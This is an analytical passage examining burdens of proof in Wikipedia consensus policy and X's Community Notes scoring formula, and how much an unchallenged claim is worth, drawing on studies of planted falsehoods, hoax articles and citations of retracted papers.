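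Outdated policies may already be a problem. In the opinion piece *We need to innovate with Wikimedia decision-making*, Lodewijk (2026), an editor since 2005, describes large Wikipedia communities whose policies date mostly from the early 2000s. Editors can add a rule for a new problem but find it very hard to agree on rethinking an old one. On a small wiki, it can be impossible to outlast a single dissenter. Lodewijk writes mainly from experience of the Dutch edition, and other editions may differ. Still, the English essay's advice would produce the opposite result if editors followed it, because they are supposed to remove a policy section that lacks consensus.

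Im and colleagues studied whether disputes ended, not whether the surviving text was true, and they did not vary the rules, so their data cannot show whether a different burden of proof would have made articles more accurate. Researchers could test this by taking deadlocked disputes about ordinary text, keeping the disputed sentence in a random half and removing it from the rest, and then asking experts which sentences were true. The policy on living people offers a rougher comparison, because the default for an accusation changes some time after the accused person dies. Researchers could compare the accuracy of disputed claims before and after the change, but they would have to allow for obituaries, which bring new sources and many new readers to the article.

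## Agreement across opposing camps: the Community Notes rule

On Wikipedia a closer weighs the arguments, but Community Notes uses a formula that turns contributors' ratings of each note into a score. X publishes the code and the data, so anyone can look up the standard of proof, which is a score of 0.40. The formula also sets a burden of proof, but this is harder to see because it comes from how the scores are estimated.

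### How the formula separates two camps

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, introduced the formula while the program was still a pilot. It predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n*, counting "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0:

predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ · *f*ₙ

The term μ is the same for every rating and reflects how favourable ratings are in general. The rater's leniency is *i*ᵤ, which is high for someone who marks nearly everything helpful. Each rater has a position *f*ᵤ on a line with opposing camps on either side of zero, and each note has a position *f*ₙ on the same line. The last term, the product of *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ, raises the predicted rating when the rater and the note are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The note's score is *i*ₙ, the approval that neither leniency nor viewpoint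 explains.

X infers which camp a rater belongs to from the ratings alone. A program searches for the values that best reproduce all the ratings at once, and people who have liked the same notes end up close together. Laprevotte puts the size of the task at about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters, and X repeats it every hour.

A small example shows how the last term absorbs one-sided approval. Suppose μ and leniency add up to 0.2 for every rater, and every rater is at either +1 or −1. Nine raters at +1 mark a note about a tax bill helpful, and one rater at −1 marks it unhelpful. To match these ratings exactly, the note's values must satisfy 0.2 + *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ = 1 and 0.2 + *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ = 0, which gives *f*ₙ = 0.5 and *i*ₙ = 0.3.

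Ten other people, five from each camp, rate a note pointing out that a photograph of a flood is three years old. Four of the five in each camp mark it helpful. The average rating is 0.8 in both camps, so *f*ₙ = 0 and *i*ₙ = 0.6. The flood note scores twice as high as the tax note, even though it has 80% approval and the tax note has 90%. Under the pilot's original 84% rule, only the tax note would have passed.

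A note is harder to score when only one camp rates it. If ten raters at +1 all mark a note helpful, the extra 0.8 could mean that the note is good or that it suits their views. The program divides the 0.8 between these explanations by minimising the squared prediction errors plus penalties of 0.15 times the square of each *i* term and of μ, and 0.03 times the square of each *f* term. Because the penalty weight is five times as large for general helpfulness (*i*) as for viewpoint (*f*), the total penalty is smallest when *f*ₙ is five times as large as *i*ₙ. The note's score, *i*ₙ, therefore cannot exceed 0.8/6, or about 0.13, however many people from that camp approve of it.

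Wojcik and colleagues tested whether this works better than counting votes. They surveyed 7,387 Twitter users, showing some a misleading post alone and others the same post with a note. Notes selected by the new formula made people 41% less likely to agree with the post, compared with 22% for notes selected by the 84% rule. Republicans found the formula's notes about 10 percentage points more helpful than those the simpler methods picked, and Democrats about three points. However, the team also used this survey to choose among several formulas, which tends to exaggerate how well the chosen one performs. In a larger survey four months later, notes reduced agreement by 26%, although that survey could include notes that scored slightly too low for display.

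To appear on X, a note needs an *i*ₙ of at least 0.40, an *f*ₙ between −0.5 and 0.5, and at least five ratings. Helpful ratings must also outnumber unhelpful ones by a large enough margin, and the note must pass some smaller checks. X waits a short time before showing a successful note. New ratings can change the result until X locks it two weeks after the note was written. In the 2022 version, a note that scored −0.08 or lower was marked as not helpful, and one that scored between the two thresholds stayed labelled "needs more ratings".

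X has since added other scoring models. One of them, introduced in late 2025, can display notes with fewer ratings, so a note that fails the original test may still appear.

### Nine ratings behind

The penalty on *i*ₙ also makes it hard for a note with few ratings to pass. Suppose a note has *k* ratings, and they exceed what the rest of the formula predicts by an average of *r*. Without the penalty, the best estimate of *i*ₙ would simply be *r*. With it, Laprevotte shows, the estimate becomes

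*i*ₙ = *r* × *k* / (*k* + 8.97).

The penalty has the same effect as starting every note with about nine imaginary ratings, each showing no more approval than the formula already predicted. These ratings aren't votes against the note, but they dilute the real votes in its favour. Their exact number, 8.97, is the penalty of 0.15 multiplied by the average number of ratings per note, about 60.

Setting *i*ₙ to 0.40 and solving for *k* gives the minimum number of ratings a note needs, 3.59/(*r* − 0.40). If *r* is 0.8, as it would be in the example if everyone in both camps marked the note helpful, nine ratings are enough. The flood note, with *r* = 0.6, needs 18 but has only ten, so its *i*ₙ is 0.32. At *r* = 0.5 a note needs 36 ratings, and at 0.40 or below no number of ratings is enough.

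Under this burden of proof, a note fails if nobody rates it, and also if only six people rate it and all find it helpful, since 0.8 × 6/14.97 is only 0.32. Wikipedia's rules call for better sources when a claim is surprising, but Community Notes applies the same nine imaginary ratings to every note, whether it corrects the date of a photograph or accuses a minister of lying.

A helpful rating can lower a note's score. Suppose nine raters have brought a note with *r* = 0.8 to a score of 0.401, just enough for display. A tenth rater, who marks most notes helpful, marks this one helpful too, but the rating exceeds the prediction by only 0.3. If the other values stay fixed, the score drops to 0.395, which is too low for display.

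To find out how many notes lack only ratings, Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that were still waiting for more ratings and met all the main conditions except the required score of 0.40. For 178,783 of them (33.7%), *r* was already above 0.40, so they would pass if more people rated them in the same way. But among those at least 180 days old, 44.3% received no ratings from established contributors after the first day, and 68.8% received none after the third. Some of these notes would probably have failed anyway, because a few early ratings can be favourable by chance.

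Each note is also getting fewer ratings. X has let AI systems write notes since July 2025. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that submissions grew by 59% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35%. These figures imply that the total number of ratings rose by only about 3%.

The burden is heaviest where there are few raters. Stewart and colleagues found that 10.9% of notes were rated helpful in languages with more than 1,000 notes, but only 7.34% in languages with between 100 and 999. The rate varies widely even among the bigger languages, from 5.83% in Polish to 24.26% in Serbian, so size is not the only factor.

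In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) found that X displayed 7.76% of notes in Greek script, compared with 10.85% of all notes. But the typical Greek note had only 19 ratings, compared with 37 for the typical note overall. After they adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek figure rose to 11.68%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the overall rate. Of the ten language groups they examined, only Hindi still fell below the overall rate. They recommend recruiting more raters in small languages rather than lowering the threshold, because a lower threshold would be riskiest where a coordinated group is easiest to assemble.

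### Displaying notes by precedent

Laprevotte's alternative publication rule replaces the note's score with four measurements for each camp: the strength of support, the strength of opposition, the number of ratings, and the number of ratings from people far from the centre. A new note passes if it does at least as well on all eight measurements as five earlier notes did when X decided to display them. The earlier notes can be about any subject, so a note about a vaccine can pass by comparison with notes about football.

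Three safeguards make the rule stricter. The note needs support equivalent to about eight typical ratings. It fails if any note that X found unhelpful did at least as well on all eight measurements. It must also still pass if one imaginary rating, as hostile as the rule allows, is added to either camp.

To test the rule, Laprevotte replayed the ratings of 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. The rule would have displayed 75.4% of the 91,670 notes that X displayed, plus 35,945 that X did not. If X used the rule alongside its existing system, 39.2% more notes would appear. Among notes that both systems displayed, the rule was faster 68.7% of the time, and its median lead across all of these notes was 0.9 hours.

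The additional notes had a median of 50 ratings, close to the median of 57 for all the notes X displayed. The rule therefore probably does less for notes that only a few people ever rate. Among users X picked at random to rate notes, 85.8% of ratings for the additional notes were favourable, compared with 90.8% for all displayed notes. Waiting until the two-week lock before deciding would remove this gap, but it would reduce the number of additional notes to 22,351 and lose the gain in speed.

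Two simpler changes did worse than the precedent rule in the replay. Laprevotte lowered the threshold in a copy of X's main scoring model from 0.40 to 0.31, which added about as many notes as the precedent rule. Among the sampled users, the share of favourable ratings was 3.4 percentage points lower for notes that only the lower threshold would have added than for notes that only the precedent rule would have added. The gap was 10.6 points when the penalty on the *i* terms was cut to a third, which would leave about three imaginary ratings instead of nine. The imaginary ratings therefore seem to screen out some poor notes, although the smaller penalty also lets one camp's approval count for more. A loosened version of X's newer scoring model did better than the precedent rule on the same kind of comparison, by 2.1 points.

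A replay can only use the ratings contributors actually gave. If the additional notes had appeared on X, many more people would have seen and rated them, and some would have tried to get them removed.

### Few notes, often late

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, analysed all 1.9 million notes that contributors had written by March 2025 and the 135 million ratings of those notes. Of the notes arguing that a post was misleading, X displayed 11.97%. Raters agreed that another 2.81% were unhelpful, and the remaining 85.22% never got a clear result. Estimates for other periods are similar. Chuai and colleagues found that X had displayed 10.0% of notes between late 2022 and mid-2024, and Laprevotte gives a figure of 9%. According to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025),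 the share had broadly declined since May 2024.

A low share isn't necessarily a fault, because not every proposed note is accurate and well written, as Jay Baxter, who led the early work on the algorithm, points out in Baxter and colleagues' interview. Several notes may also compete to appear under the same post. But competition can't explain most of the shortfall, because research that Laprevotte cites found that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never get one displayed. Raters agreed to reject fewer than 3% of notes, so the usual outcome is the default of no finding either way.

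Notes that succeed often arrive late. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that in early 2025 half of them passed within 4 hours 47 minutes of submission, and within 15 hours 17 minutes of the original post. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports a similar median delay of 15.3 hours after the post, but a mean of 65.7 hours, because some notes take many days. Most of the typical delay seems to come before anyone writes the successful note, so even an instant decision would leave many posts uncorrected for hours.

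The interviewer told X's team that a typical post gets half its views within about 79 minutes. Baxter and his colleague Keith Coleman replied that this figure covers all posts, most of which hardly anyone sees, and that posts that receive notes typically keep attracting large audiences for up to 24 hours. They added that X notifies people who engaged with a post before its note appeared, and that a note about an image or video can appear automatically on every copy. Counting only each note's first appearance therefore makes the system look slower than it is. Even so, studies that Laprevotte cites found that notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement.

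About 30% of displayed notes later disappear. Chuai and colleagues found that the number of ratings jumped by 89.5% when notes that later disappeared first went on display, but by only 17.3% for notes that lasted. Notes on posts by verified users and accounts with many followers were more likely to disappear. The team then reran the scoring without post-display ratings from people who usually disagreed with the note's author. This raised the scores of notes that had disappeared more than those of notes that had lasted, even though these people had supplied only 7.9% of the ratings in the hours around display.

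Some of these people may have spotted real faults, and others may have disliked the correction or been following instructions. Columbia Journalism Review describes a case involving such instructions. A note refuting a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy was rated helpful within about three hours. The person who ran a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers then asked them to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later it had lost its helpful status. The timing suggests that the campaign worked but doesn't prove it. The Tow Center, a journalism research group, found at least 20 other cases in which this channel or another made similar requests.

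### Notes that divide people

If one camp marks a note helpful and the other marks it unhelpful, more ratings will not get it shown. In the earlier example, such a note scores at most 0.3 whether it is true or false. But a note doesn't need unanimous approval. With the same starting values, if everyone in one camp approved, the score would reach the 0.40 threshold once a fifth of the other camp also approved, provided there were enough ratings to outweigh the nine imaginary ones.

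In 13 countries, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti estimated the political leanings of X accounts from the members of parliament each account followed. These estimates matched well with the positions that the Community Notes formula infers from ratings alone. In the United States, 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of the line, and 94.6% of notes on posts by Democratic members fell on the other. In Japan and Brazil, the line also reflected attitudes towards elites.

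The formula identifies the main political divide in each country, so notes on subjects that split people along that divide should have trouble passing. The study tested this on four elections by comparing notes about each election with all notes from the same weeks.

| Election | Election notes displayed | All notes displayed |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
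| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By contrast, 39% of notes about scams, frauds and impersonation were displayed. The pattern also holds for individual accounts. Only 3% of Elon Musk's posts with proposed notes had one that passed, and fewer than 0.1% of the Kamala Harris campaign's did.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that the system "undermoderates" polarising content by design, whether or not the notes are factual. The design makes this possible, but they didn't check the accuracy of the notes in each group, so their comparison doesn't measure how many good notes go undisplayed. People may write worse notes during elections, or use them to argue about opinions that no source could settle. Good evidence seems to help, since 21.3% of American notes that cited a professional fact-check were displayed, well above the average.

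The researchers also point out that X could change how much of this material it withholds by adjusting the threshold or the penalties. No setting eliminates the trade-off, because a rule that requires support from both camps will withhold a true note if one camp rejects it.

### More than one kind of disagreement

All of this assumes a single line can describe who disagrees with whom. Wojcik and colleagues chose one line in 2022 because they had little data, and adding another barely improved the predictions. They expected to add more as the program grew, but each of X's scoring models still uses only one.

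Andreou and Sirivianos tested that choice on a much larger set of ratings. They withheld 2% of the ratings, fitted the formula to the rest and measured how well it predicted the withheld ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.377 with no line, 0.309 with one and 0.290 with two. A third line reduced the error by less than 0.001. When they shuffled the ratings at random, two lines predicted no better than none, so the improvement was not just a result of giving the formula more freedom.

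The researchers interpret the main line as left against right and the second as trust in institutions, because notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine lie furthest out on the second. To check that the second line reflected raters' outlook and not just the subject of the notes, they removed all notes on those two topics and estimated raters' positions from the rest. Those positions still helped to predict how the same people rated notes on COVID-19 and Ukraine. This is good evidence that a single political line leaves something out, but weaker evidence about what it leaves out. The researchers had no direct measure of trust, and they could not show that the outlook that carried over between topics was the one they had labelled.

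Suppose a note corrects a claim about vaccine side effects by citing a national health agency. Half the raters on the left and half of those on the right trust the agency and mark the note helpful. The others mark it unhelpful. Using only the political divide, the formula scores the note as mediocre and cannot distinguish it from a badly written one that gets a lukewarm response from everyone.

Notes like this often go undisplayed. Andreou and Sirivianos took the notes that divided people least along political lines and had at least 100 ratings, then sorted them by distance from the centre of the trust line. X had displayed 71.5% of the closest fifth but only 11.7% of the furthest fifth.

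The researchers found that a formula with two lines would still exclude these notes, because their *i*ₙ was low in both versions and the threshold would be the same. The extra line adds information about who supports a note, and X would have to decide how to use it. Requiring agreement across both divides would withhold even more notes, while accepting agreement across either one would let more through. The argument for requiring agreement between left and right seems to apply to trust in institutions as well, which suggests the stricter option, but that would make it even harder to correct a claim about vaccines.

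### The case for a high bar

Wojcik and colleagues deliberately made the formula strict because they preferred missing some good notes to displaying bad ones, which could harm the community and its reputation. Three arguments support that choice, but they don't all support the same part of the formula.

A few ratings can mislead by chance. Suppose each rater has a 50% chance of marking a mediocre note helpful, independently of the others. Among 100,000 mediocre notes, about 3,100 would get five favourable ratings out of five, but only about 200 would get nine out of nine. This is a good reason to wait for more ratings, but it doesn't show that nine imaginary ratings is the right number.

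Another argument is that organised groups could easily meet a low threshold. Because a rater's camp depends only on past ratings, a group can make some accounts look left-wing and others right-wing, then have them all approve the same note. *Gaming Consensus* (2026), which Baxter and Coleman co-wrote, calls the result synthetic consensus. Using X's historical data, the paper found that fewer than ten ratings could push up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold. It also showed that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score. X has since added defences against such attacks.

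However, the high bar makes it easier to attack good notes. In Laprevotte's simulations, five established accounts could get 4.0% of pending notes displayed, but just one could remove 24.4% of displayed notes, and five could remove 66.4%. Many displayed notes pass only narrowly, with a median score of about 0.416 in Laprevotte's reconstruction, so a small drop in score can remove them. Adding the precedent rule would reduce the share that one account could remove to 5.6%, but it would raise the share of pending notes that five accounts could promote to 17.7%. These figures come from a simplified copy of X's system and the real ones may differ, but they suggest that the burden of proof favours an attacker who wants a post to go uncorrected.

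X's team also argues that the system depends on trust. Coleman says in the interview that showing a correct note may do harm if readers feel it is unfair, because they may then trust other notes less. Baxter adds that a note can only be so useful if people who usually disagree cannot agree on it. The survey in which Republicans preferred the formula's notes gives this some support, though it didn't test whether seeing a true but divisive note makes people distrust other notes.

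The trust argument supports withholding notes that one camp rejects, but it doesn't apply to the flood note, which both camps liked and too few people rated. The case for a high bar for such notes is that a few favorable ratings could result from chance or manipulation. X could address both problems by asking more people to rate them.

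## When silence counts as agreement

An edit that nobody objects to stays on Wikipedia, and other editors may treat it as agreed, whereas a Community Note that nobody rates fails. A rule that accepts a claim if nobody contests it treats silence as concession. This saves a lot of work, because most edits are uncontroversial and few people bother to say they approve of one. How well the rule separates true claims from false ones depends on how often people object to the false ones, which researchers have measured for a few kinds of error.

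### Edits, deletions and abandoned arguments

Wikipedia's consensus policy presumes that an edit has agreement until somebody disputes it. Wikipedia's essay on silence and consensus, which is contributors' advice and not policy, expands on this presumption. Editors learn whether others accept a new sentence by seeing whether it survives and whether anyone builds on it. The presumption grows stronger the longer the sentence stands and the more visible it is, but it never becomes final.

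Proposed deletion, by contrast, has a seven-day deadline for objections. An editor can use it for an article that clearly doesn't belong on Wikipedia but isn't bad enough for an administrator to delete on sight. Anyone who objects in time stops the proposal, and about 75% of proposals end in deletion (Gelley 2013, *Investigating Deletion in Wikipedia*). A full deletion discussion keeps the article unless editors agree to delete it, so silence can remove an article that a divided discussion would have kept.

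It is also harder to object late to a deletion than to an unreverted edit. An unreverted sentence stays visible, so a reader can still dispute it a year later. After a deletion, the public log keeps only basic details, so someone who could have defended the article may never learn that it existed.

An editor can also fall silent partway through an argument, like the one who knew that the small-town bridge opened in 1913 but got tired of arguing and left. Under the essay, the colleague who wrote 1911 should not assume consent until they have notified the missing editor and warned that continued silence will count as agreement. An editor can also leave without conceding, by stating that the discussion has reached an impasse and that the other side is free to seek dispute resolution. Without that option, whoever stopped first would lose, so both editors would have a reason to keep repeating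 themselves.

The essay limits the approach to decisions for which a weak consensus is enough and excludes those for which Wikipedia's rules require a discussion. It recommends explicit agreement for decisions that affect a real person, such as blocking an editor or using contentious material about a living person. Editors may also ignore vandals and trolls without conceding anything to them.

### Five readings of the same silence

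The essay's caution comes partly from a problem known as Warnock's dilemma, after Bryan Warnock, who described it in a message to an online discussion. When a post gets no reply, Warnock pointed out, there are five possible explanations:

- The post is correct and leaves nothing to add.
- The post is nonsense, and nobody wants to waste energy on it.
- Nobody read it.
- Nobody understood it, and nobody will ask.
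- Nobody cares.

Only the first of these is agreement, and the second is close to its opposite. The author sees the same thing in every case.

According to a Latin proverb at the top of the essay, silence counts as agreement only if the silent person "ought to have spoken and was able to". This rules out people who never saw the post and people who saw it but had no way of knowing it was wrong.

### How much silence is worth

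Suppose editors add 1,000 claims to Wikipedia, of which 100 are false. Other editors challenge 40 of the false claims and 18 of the 900 true ones. That leaves 942 unchallenged claims, of which 882 are true. An unchallenged claim therefore has a 94% chance of being true, up from 90% before anyone could object.

In general, let π be the share of claims that are false, *d* the probability that somebody challenges a false claim, and *a* the probability that somebody challenges a true one. A claim is both true and unchallenged with probability (1 − π)(1 − *a*), and both false and unchallenged with probability π(1 − *d*). The chance that an unchallenged claim is true is then

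P(true given silence) = (1 − π)(1 − *a*) / [(1 − π)(1 − *a*) + π(1 − *d*)].

In the example, π is 0.10, *a* is 0.02 and *d* is 0.4, which gives 94%. If *d* rises to 0.9, only 10 of the 892 unchallenged claims are false, and the result is 99%. The share of unchallenged claims that are false is nearly six times as high when *d* is 0.4 as when it is 0.9.

The formula is easier to interpret as odds. Silence multiplies the odds that a claim is true by (1 − *a*)/(1 − *d*), which is about 1.6 when *d* is 0.4 and 9.8 when *d* is 0.9. If *a* and *d* are equal, the ratio is 1 and silence is not evidence either way, even where people object constantly. Silence supports a claim only if people are more likely to object to false claims than to true ones.

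The rate of objections is therefore a poor guide to whether unopposed deletions are correct. Roughly a quarter of proposed deletions don't go through. Suppose somebody objected to each of those, and a fifth of all proposals are mistaken. If people oppose 85% of the mistaken proposals and 10% of the sound ones, they oppose 25% overall, and 96% of the unopposed deletions are correct. If they oppose a quarter of each kind, the overall rate is still 25%, but only 80% of the unopposed deletions are correct, the same share as if every proposed deletion went through.

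Gelley's data give some reason to worry about who is in a position to object. They cover about 2,500 articles that administrators removed in late 2011 through speedy deletion, the faster procedure for the most obvious cases. For 76% of them, the creator had joined Wikipedia that same day, and 72% had had only one editor. If proposed deletions are at all similar, the outcome of many depends on whether one newcomer comes back within a week and understands the notice.

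### False claims planted on purpose

To measure *d*, researchers need claims that they know to be false whether or not any editor objected. The most direct way to get such claims is to make them up. For *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (2008), the philosopher P.D. Magnus added small falsehoods to articles about philosophers in late 2007 and recorded what happened over the next 48 hours. One was that Gottfried Leibniz wrote in a shorthand based on binary numbers, and another was that Norwood Russell Hanson entertained dinner guests with card tricks.

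Magnus's raw data, published as *Fibs in the Wikipedia*, cover 36 falsehoods. Editors removed 15 of them (42%) within the 48 hours, marked three more as doubtful or in need of a citation, and left 18 alone. So *d* was about 0.4, or 0.5 if marking a claim counts as challenging it.

Even 0.4 may be too high for an isolated false claim, because editors who find one bad edit often check the same person's other edits. On three occasions a single editor removed three of the falsehoods in a row, and one of these editors described their work on Wikipedia as mostly vandal patrol. If each run of three counts as one discovery, the rate falls to 9 out of 30, or 30%. Anderson notes in *48 Hours on Wikipedia*, a summary of the study for a publishing blog, that Magnus tried to avoid leaving such a trail, but editors on vandal patrol still fixed 20–25% of the falsehoods.

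This may help explain why Wikipedia did so much better in an earlier test. Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006) reports that Alexander Halavais, a professor, inserted errors such as a false claim that *The Rescuers Down Under* had won an Oscar for film editing. Volunteers removed all of them within three hours. If Halavais made the changes from one account, a volunteer who found one error could have used it to find the rest.

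Editors removed 13 of Magnus's 36 falsehoods within six hours, but only two more over the rest of the two days. After that, finding one could depend on luck. A claim that David Hume had wrestled with sportsmen in Bristol went unchallenged for almost 52 hours, until a vandal filled part of the article with obscenities. The editor who came to undo the damage noticed the claim and asked for a citation two minutes later.

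Magnus repeated the test and found "surprisingly similar results", reported in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* (2023). In a blog post about the new study, *It took me years to write it* (2023), Magnus mentions the computer scientist Jim Hendler's remark that Wikipedia had changed its culture and practices to address some early worries about it. Those changes may have improved Wikipedia in other ways, but they don't seem to have much affected how quickly editors catch an invented detail in a philosopher's biography.

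Both tests were small and covered one subject, and Magnus describes the original methods as crude. The tests also can't give a value of *d* for Wikipedia as a whole. In *On Trusting Wikipedia*, Magnus argues that its articles vary too much for any single verdict on their reliability. The same is probably true of how closely people watch them.

### Hoaxes, caught and uncaught

In a much larger study, *Disinformation on the Web*, Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016) collected 21,218 Wikipedia hoaxes, which are articles about people, events or things that their creators had made up. Volunteers known as patrollers review each new article, usually within an hour of its creation, and either mark it as legitimate or flag it as suspicious. Other editors can flag it later. They counted an article as a hoax if someone had flagged it and editors had deleted it after a discussion.

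Editors flagged 90% of these hoaxes within an hour of the patroller's review, which in practice means during it. They had flagged 92% after a day and 96% after a month. About 1% lasted more than a year. But a hoax that survived its first day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting at least another year.

These figures qualify the essay's idea that agreement grows stronger with time. If editors hardly ever flag genuine articles, a day of silence multiplies the odds that an article is genuine by about 12, because only 8% of the hoaxes last that long. The following month of silence only doubles those odds. Most of the evidence comes from the patroller's review, and later weeks add little because few people are checking.

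The figures are also too favourable to Wikipedia, because the 21,218 hoaxes include only those that someone flagged. The undetected ones barely affect what is known about the first hour, but they could completely change the results for later years. Suppose that for every 100 hoaxes editors eventually catch, they never catch another ten. The share flagged within a day would fall only from 92% to 84%, but the number lasting more than a year would rise from one to 11.

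Wikipedia contained at least some hoaxes that nobody had detected. Kumar and colleagues trained a computer program to recognise hoaxes and ran it on Wikipedia's entire editing history. It flagged an article about "Steve Moertel", supposedly a popcorn entrepreneur born in Cairo, which had been on the site for six years and 11 months. An editor confirmed the hoax and deleted the article.

A large readership doesn't guarantee discovery. Hoaxes with more daily visitors tended to disappear sooner, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Of the 1,175 hoaxes that survived at least a week, 375 had more than 1,000 views and 24 had more than 10,000.

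The researchers tested whether readers can recognise a hoax, using 64 that had lasted at least a month and attracted a steady audience. They paired each with several genuine articles of similar length and formatting, and asked paid online workers to pick out the fake in each pair without searching the web. The workers were right 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The program scored 86% on the same pairs, largely because it could use information the workers didn't have, such as the creator's editing history and whether other articles had mentioned the subject beforehand. When the researchers limited it to the article's appearance, it scored 47%.

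The workers tended to suspect short articles with few links, although the hoax was generally the longer article in each pair. These hoaxes were unusually successful, so people would probably do better on typical ones. But the workers knew that one article in every pair was fake. An ordinary reader has no such warning and may not consider that an article could be fake.

Editors also misjudge articles by their appearance. Kumar and colleagues found 960 articles that somebody had flagged as hoaxes and editors had then cleared. These articles had even less of Wikipedia's usual formatting than the successful hoaxes. A newcomer who writes a true but untidy article is therefore more likely to face a challenge, and a careful hoaxer is less likely to. In the formula, this raises *a* for the newcomer's article and lowers *d* for the hoaxer's, so silence is weaker evidence for both.

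### Sources that journals have withdrawn

Hoaxers try to avoid discovery, but some errors are public knowledge. When a scientific paper turns out to be fraudulent or badly mistaken, the journal can retract it, or formally withdraw it, but a Wikipedia article may go on citing it. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how long such citations remain. Its sample came from an outside database of retractions, so it could include errors that no Wikipedia editor had noticed.

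They found 1,181 citations of retracted papers, 845 of which were problematic. Editors had added 608 of these before the retraction and the other 237 afterwards without mentioning the retraction. The researchers suggest that some of those later editors were working from old downloads or had copied the reference from another paper, and so never saw the journal's notice.

The researchers counted a citation as corrected if an editor removed it or put a visible warning in the article's text. The median time to correction was 3.68 years, counted from when the paper was both retracted and cited. The typical delay ranged from 228 days in the physical sciences to 2,720 days in the life sciences, and was 1,846 days in the health sciences. In Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*, Kurek, who has researched how editors maintain articles on the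 war in Ukraine, says that "Wikipedia eventually gets it right" but that a delay of nearly four years is substantial. The first claim may be too favourable, since editors had still not corrected 278 of the 845 citations (32.9%) by October 2024.

Shi and colleagues estimated hazard ratios to see which features of a citation went with faster correction. A hazard ratio of 2 means that, at any given moment, a citation with some feature is corrected at twice the rate of an otherwise similar one without it. The largest was 2.34, for citations that an automated program called RetractionBot had flagged. The bot adds its warning to the list of references, which many readers never read, so the researchers didn't count that warning as a correction. The warning mainly alerts editors, who then have to decide what to do about the text. The researchers treated each citation as unflagged until the day the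 bot reached it, so that the time it had already gone uncorrected would not count as time after a flag.

Editors also acted faster when the paper was free to read (1.68), when whoever first cited it had described it as controversial (1.63), and when it had more mentions on Twitter (1.62), though this last advantage faded with time. They acted more slowly when other scientists had cited the paper heavily (0.85 for each standard deviation of the log citation count), perhaps because editors hesitate to challenge a paper that looks authoritative.

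The number of people who had edited the page made no detectable difference. Pages in more of Wikipedia's subject categories did better (1.27), and the researchers think this is because editors doing systematic clean-up use the categories to find their work. If so, a few people looking for a particular kind of error achieve more than many who came to the page for other reasons. The study is observational, so the citations that were corrected quickly may have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure.

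Some of the sentences that cite retracted papers are probably true despite the bad source, and editors may have left them alone because they knew this. The study therefore measures how often editors notice a problem with a source, which is only part of noticing a false claim.

The table applies the formula to the results of all three studies, with π = 0.10 and *a* = 0.02 as before. For the retracted papers, an "error" is a source that the journal has withdrawn.

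| Kind of error | Time allowed | Share caught (*d*) | Chance that an unchallenged item is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnus's planted falsehoods | 48 hours | 42% | 94% |
| Citations of retracted papers | 1,000 days | 33% | 93% |
| Hoax articles that editors eventually caught | 1 day | 92% | 99% |

The real share of errors surely differs among the three, so only the contrast between the rows means much. Nearly three years of silence about a retracted source is weaker evidence than one day of silence about a new article, even allowing for undetected hoaxes.

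### When silence is informative

Patrollers check almost every one of the new articles for fakes. Kumar and colleagues count 12,901 hoaxes that the patroller correctly flagged and 2,692 that the patroller let through, so patrollers caught about 83% of the hoaxes that were eventually found. The patroller's mark at least rules out one of Warnock's explanations, that nobody read the article. We can't rule that out for an old sentence that nobody has reverted, because it has no such mark.

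The person who looks also needs a reason to object. Readers of the Hanson article had no obvious reason to doubt the card tricks, and believing in them would have done the readers no harm. Sometimes only the person who invented a claim knows that it is false. *News and notes* (2014), in Wikipedia's community newspaper, *The Signpost*, describes how the journalist EJ Dickson and a friend added a joke to an article when they were students. Five years later, Dickson saw a *New Yorker* editor share the passage on Twitter as though it were true. Wikipedia editors removed it only after Dickson confessed in print.

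Even a suspicious reader may give up if checking takes too long. An opinion piece in The Signpost (2013) distinguishes false statements by how their authors source them. Editors often remove or tag a statement with no reference, because anyone can see the reference is missing. But an author can take a minute to cite a book that doesn't support the statement, or doesn't exist, and an editor may need an afternoon at a library to disprove it. The results for retracted papers fit this pattern, since editors were faster when they could read the paper for free and when a bot had already done the checking.

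Even a formal review can miss a false claim when checking it takes a lot of work. Kumar and colleagues describe a hoax Wikipedia article about a war called the "Bicholim conflict", which was elaborate enough to earn "good article" status, an award for quality. It kept that status for about five years, until somebody exposed it in 2012. Editors had clearly reviewed and approved the article, but their approval was weak evidence that the war took place if they hadn't checked.

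Silence can also make a false claim harder to challenge later. A journalist may copy an unsourced statement from Wikipedia, and an editor may then cite the journalist's article as its source. The news site Inverse calls this citogenesis and notes that nobody knows how common it is because it is so hard to detect. An invented Aboriginal god named "Jar'Edo Wens" lasted about a decade on Wikipedia, and Kumar and colleagues report that at least one nonfiction book listed him as real. By then, an editor who doubted that the god was real would have found a printed source that listed him. A claim's age is therefore better evidence if its sources are older than its appearance on Wikipedia.

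How far to trust an unchallenged claim depends on who looked at it, whether they had any reason to object and how much effort an objection would have taken. Wikipedia records who reviewed a new article, but seldom who checked an individual sentence. Other systems try to make silence more informative by paying people to find errors or, as in AI debate, by assigning an opponent to look for them. An opponent with too little space to answer every point can still leave a false one unchallenged.

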